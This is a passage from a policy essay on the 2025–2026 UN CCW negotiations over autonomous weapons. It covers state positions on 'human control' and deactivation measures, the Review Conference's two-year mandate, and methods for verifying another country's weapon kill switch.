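Much of the last session was about the words "human control". One proposed edit would have required people to keep the capacity to act on their judgement for as long as the weapon operates. For a weapon in flight, that would have come close to requiring a working abort command throughout its flight. Singapore objected that the requirement contradicts the idea of autonomy and is impossible in practice, according to another United Nations transcript from that week. Its example was air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person has no time to intervene.

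Singapore is right about individual shots, but a crew that can't abort a particular interceptor can still switch off a malfunctioning battery before it fires the next one. On the Gettysburg, about a minute passed between the two missiles. Singapore's example also has little bearing on a drone that flies for 20 minutes, because its operator would have plenty of time to stop it if the link worked.

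Israel objected to the phrase "human judgment and control" because some people might read it as requiring continuous supervision. It preferred "control and human judgment", and noted that people can also exercise judgment when they design a weapon, plan its mission and activate it. Türkiye also stated for the record that the text doesn't require constant direct control. On this view, people can exercise all the necessary control before launch, and an abort command is one option among several.

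The United States went further and opposed the term "human control" itself. Reaching Critical Will, which campaigns for disarmament, reports in its *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* that in 2025 the United States argued that the term was new and not a requirement of international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict). It also argued that states understood the term differently, and that the group should describe existing legal duties and specific measures in detail. In March 2026, it proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, Varella reports, and many delegations rejected this as too weak.

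The American argument has some merit, since a requirement for a working abort command is more specific than one for "control". A detailed list of measures could protect civilians better than an impressive phrase. But good faith is a poor substitute for a way to stop the weapon, as the crew of the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado acted in good faith and still killed the two airmen.

Russia accepts that human control matters, but wants each state to choose the form and methods of that control. At a preparatory meeting the week after the report's adoption, Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions and said autonomous weapons could reduce harm, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Yet in the last session Russia had proposed adding a passage, agreed in 2019, that lists "risk of loss of control of the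 system" among the risks to consider. The passage would make states consider that risk without obliging them to fit any particular safeguard.

China told the other delegations that it had made concessions and still had concerns, without listing them in its general remarks. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted in 2025 on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of these weapons. Most states wanted to delete it. Under the December draft, a weapon can count as lethal even if its use kills nobody.

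### A list of options or a list of duties

India was broadly satisfied with the paragraphs on the human role, but thought the measures for carrying them out needed more work, according to the United Nations transcript of 3 September. It wanted measures that armed forces could apply in practice, and careful use of verbs such as "must" and "should" to avoid deciding the text's legal status in advance. It was also worried about weapons ending up in the wrong hands. India's concern about verbs applies to the deactivation measure as much as to the others, though India did not single it out.

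Canada said it did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations, so a state could choose those that suited the circumstances. The Red Cross disagreed, arguing that every measure was required for every autonomous weapon, though the details would vary. It added that two of the measures, cited by letters that fit deactivation and the limits on use, were already mild because they required only that a user be able to act, without specifying when anyone must. It argued that these measures would become meaningless if states also treated them as optional.

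The Red Cross has the better argument on deactivation. A state that chooses its own measures can limit the area where a weapon operates but omit a way to stop it. The limit keeps the weapon away from people outside the area, but it doesn't protect people who enter after the launch, as a stop can. Canada's flexible approach still makes sense for the details, because a ship's gun and a long-range drone need different kinds of stop.

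Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, thought the September revision could make the measures look like a list of options, and objected to the words "as feasible" in the paragraph on human judgement. Sri Lanka warned that a commander could call human control unfeasible during intense fighting. That worry is realistic, because intense fighting is when jamming is heaviest and operators have the least time.

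The Red Cross and the campaigners also want to ban autonomous weapons that target people. The Red Cross would further limit autonomous weapons to attacking things that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers one day but is carrying civilians again by the time a weapon strikes. An operator with a working abort command might save the passengers, but only after noticing the change. The proposed restriction would keep the weapon from attacking buses at all, without relying on a communications link, though armies would have to give up some lawful targets.

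### Two more years

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September and recommended that the November conference endorse the text and decide how the work should continue. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, then proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft protocol. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a slower plan from the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, with 15 negotiating days in each of two years and a draft protocol by 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

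The plan became weaker still at the Review Conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November. The 128 parties agreed to spend two years on "the elaboration of an international instrument", in the words of the conference president, Julien Thöni, quoted in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". According to Jurist, a legal news site, the experts will meet in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only after the drafting whether the result is a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

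Jurist attributes the failure to agree on treaty negotiations to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covered these weapons. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but the conference can adopt a decision only if every party agrees. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement" but also spoke of a glass half full or half empty.

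No new binding rule on deactivation will take effect before 2028, and a voluntary framework might not bind anyone even then. The consensus rule also makes a loose measure easier to keep than to tighten, because one country can block a definition of "timely" or a reliability figure. But the major military powers did join the consensus in September. If deactivation is still in the text, supporters of a stricter rule can start from wording that the United States, Russia, China and India have all accepted.

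Countries that want to move faster can agree on a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did with cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty could have a strict deactivation rule, but Russia and the United States would probably stay out, as they did then.

### Checking another country's kill switch

Even with a strict rule, governments would be unsure whether others were following it. The December draft does not provide for inspections. It encourages states to exchange legal review practices voluntarily, while respecting national security and commercial secrets. A government could learn more in several ways, but each would require the weapon's owner to reveal some information.

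| Method | What it can show | What the owner may give away |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the weapon | Whether it has a receiver and a separate cut-off | Its layout and parts |
| Watching abort tests | How often the command works in those conditions | Its range and reaction time, and perhaps its radio frequency |
| Reading the software | What the weapon should do when a command arrives or contact is lost | The conditions an enemy could fake |
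| Checking records of attacks | Whether operators sent abort commands and the weapons obeyed | Tactics and past mistakes |

Under nuclear arms treaties, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles while covers hid the design. Inspectors could check a weapon for a receiver for the deactivation signal in a similar way, but they would also have to know that the receiver works.

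Witnessed tests would help with that. By the same arithmetic as for flight termination systems, 29 successful aborts in a row show a reliability of at least 0.9 with 95 per cent confidence, and 299 show 0.99. The owner could afford 29 tests by using reusable drones without warheads. But the owner would choose a test range with little radio interference, so the results would be weak evidence of how the system performs on a battlefield full of jammers. If the inspectors brought their own jammer, they would learn how much jamming it takes to defeat the link, which the owner would want to keep secret.

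Software is harder still to check, because the owner can replace it after the inspectors leave. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the version they tested, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program, and compare it with the fingerprint of the software on weapons in service. They would need access to those weapons and a way to read the program without relying on the weapon's own computer to report it accurately.

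The arms control researchers Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested in 2013 that states could use fingerprints for records of attacks. A state would keep each record secret and give an international body only its fingerprint. If someone later questioned an attack, the state would hand over the record, and inspectors would check that it matched the fingerprint. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal the record's contents, but it would make later changes detectable. It can't show that the original record was true, however, and if a drone has lost contact, the explosion may destroy its record.

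Governments have a good reason to keep some details of a kill switch secret. An enemy that knows how long a drone waits for a renewal before breaking off also knows how long to jam it. The authentication method is less sensitive, since a well-designed code stays secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An owner could therefore demonstrate an abort with test keys and reveal the code's design, while keeping the frequencies and the lost-link response secret. That would show that a kill switch exists, though not how it would perform in a war.

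Some governments will refuse even that. Türkiye stated before the report's adoption that nothing in it should require states to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. A state with no effective way to stop its weapons also has a reason to keep their design secret, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a state is protecting a good stop mechanism or hiding the lack of one.

For now, the most practical check may be to examine weapons after an attack, which doesn't require the owner's permission. Investigators did this in Zaporizhzhia and found no antennas for contacting an operator. Such a finding can show that a drone could not have received a radio command. Finding a receiver would have shown much less, because it might never have been switched on.
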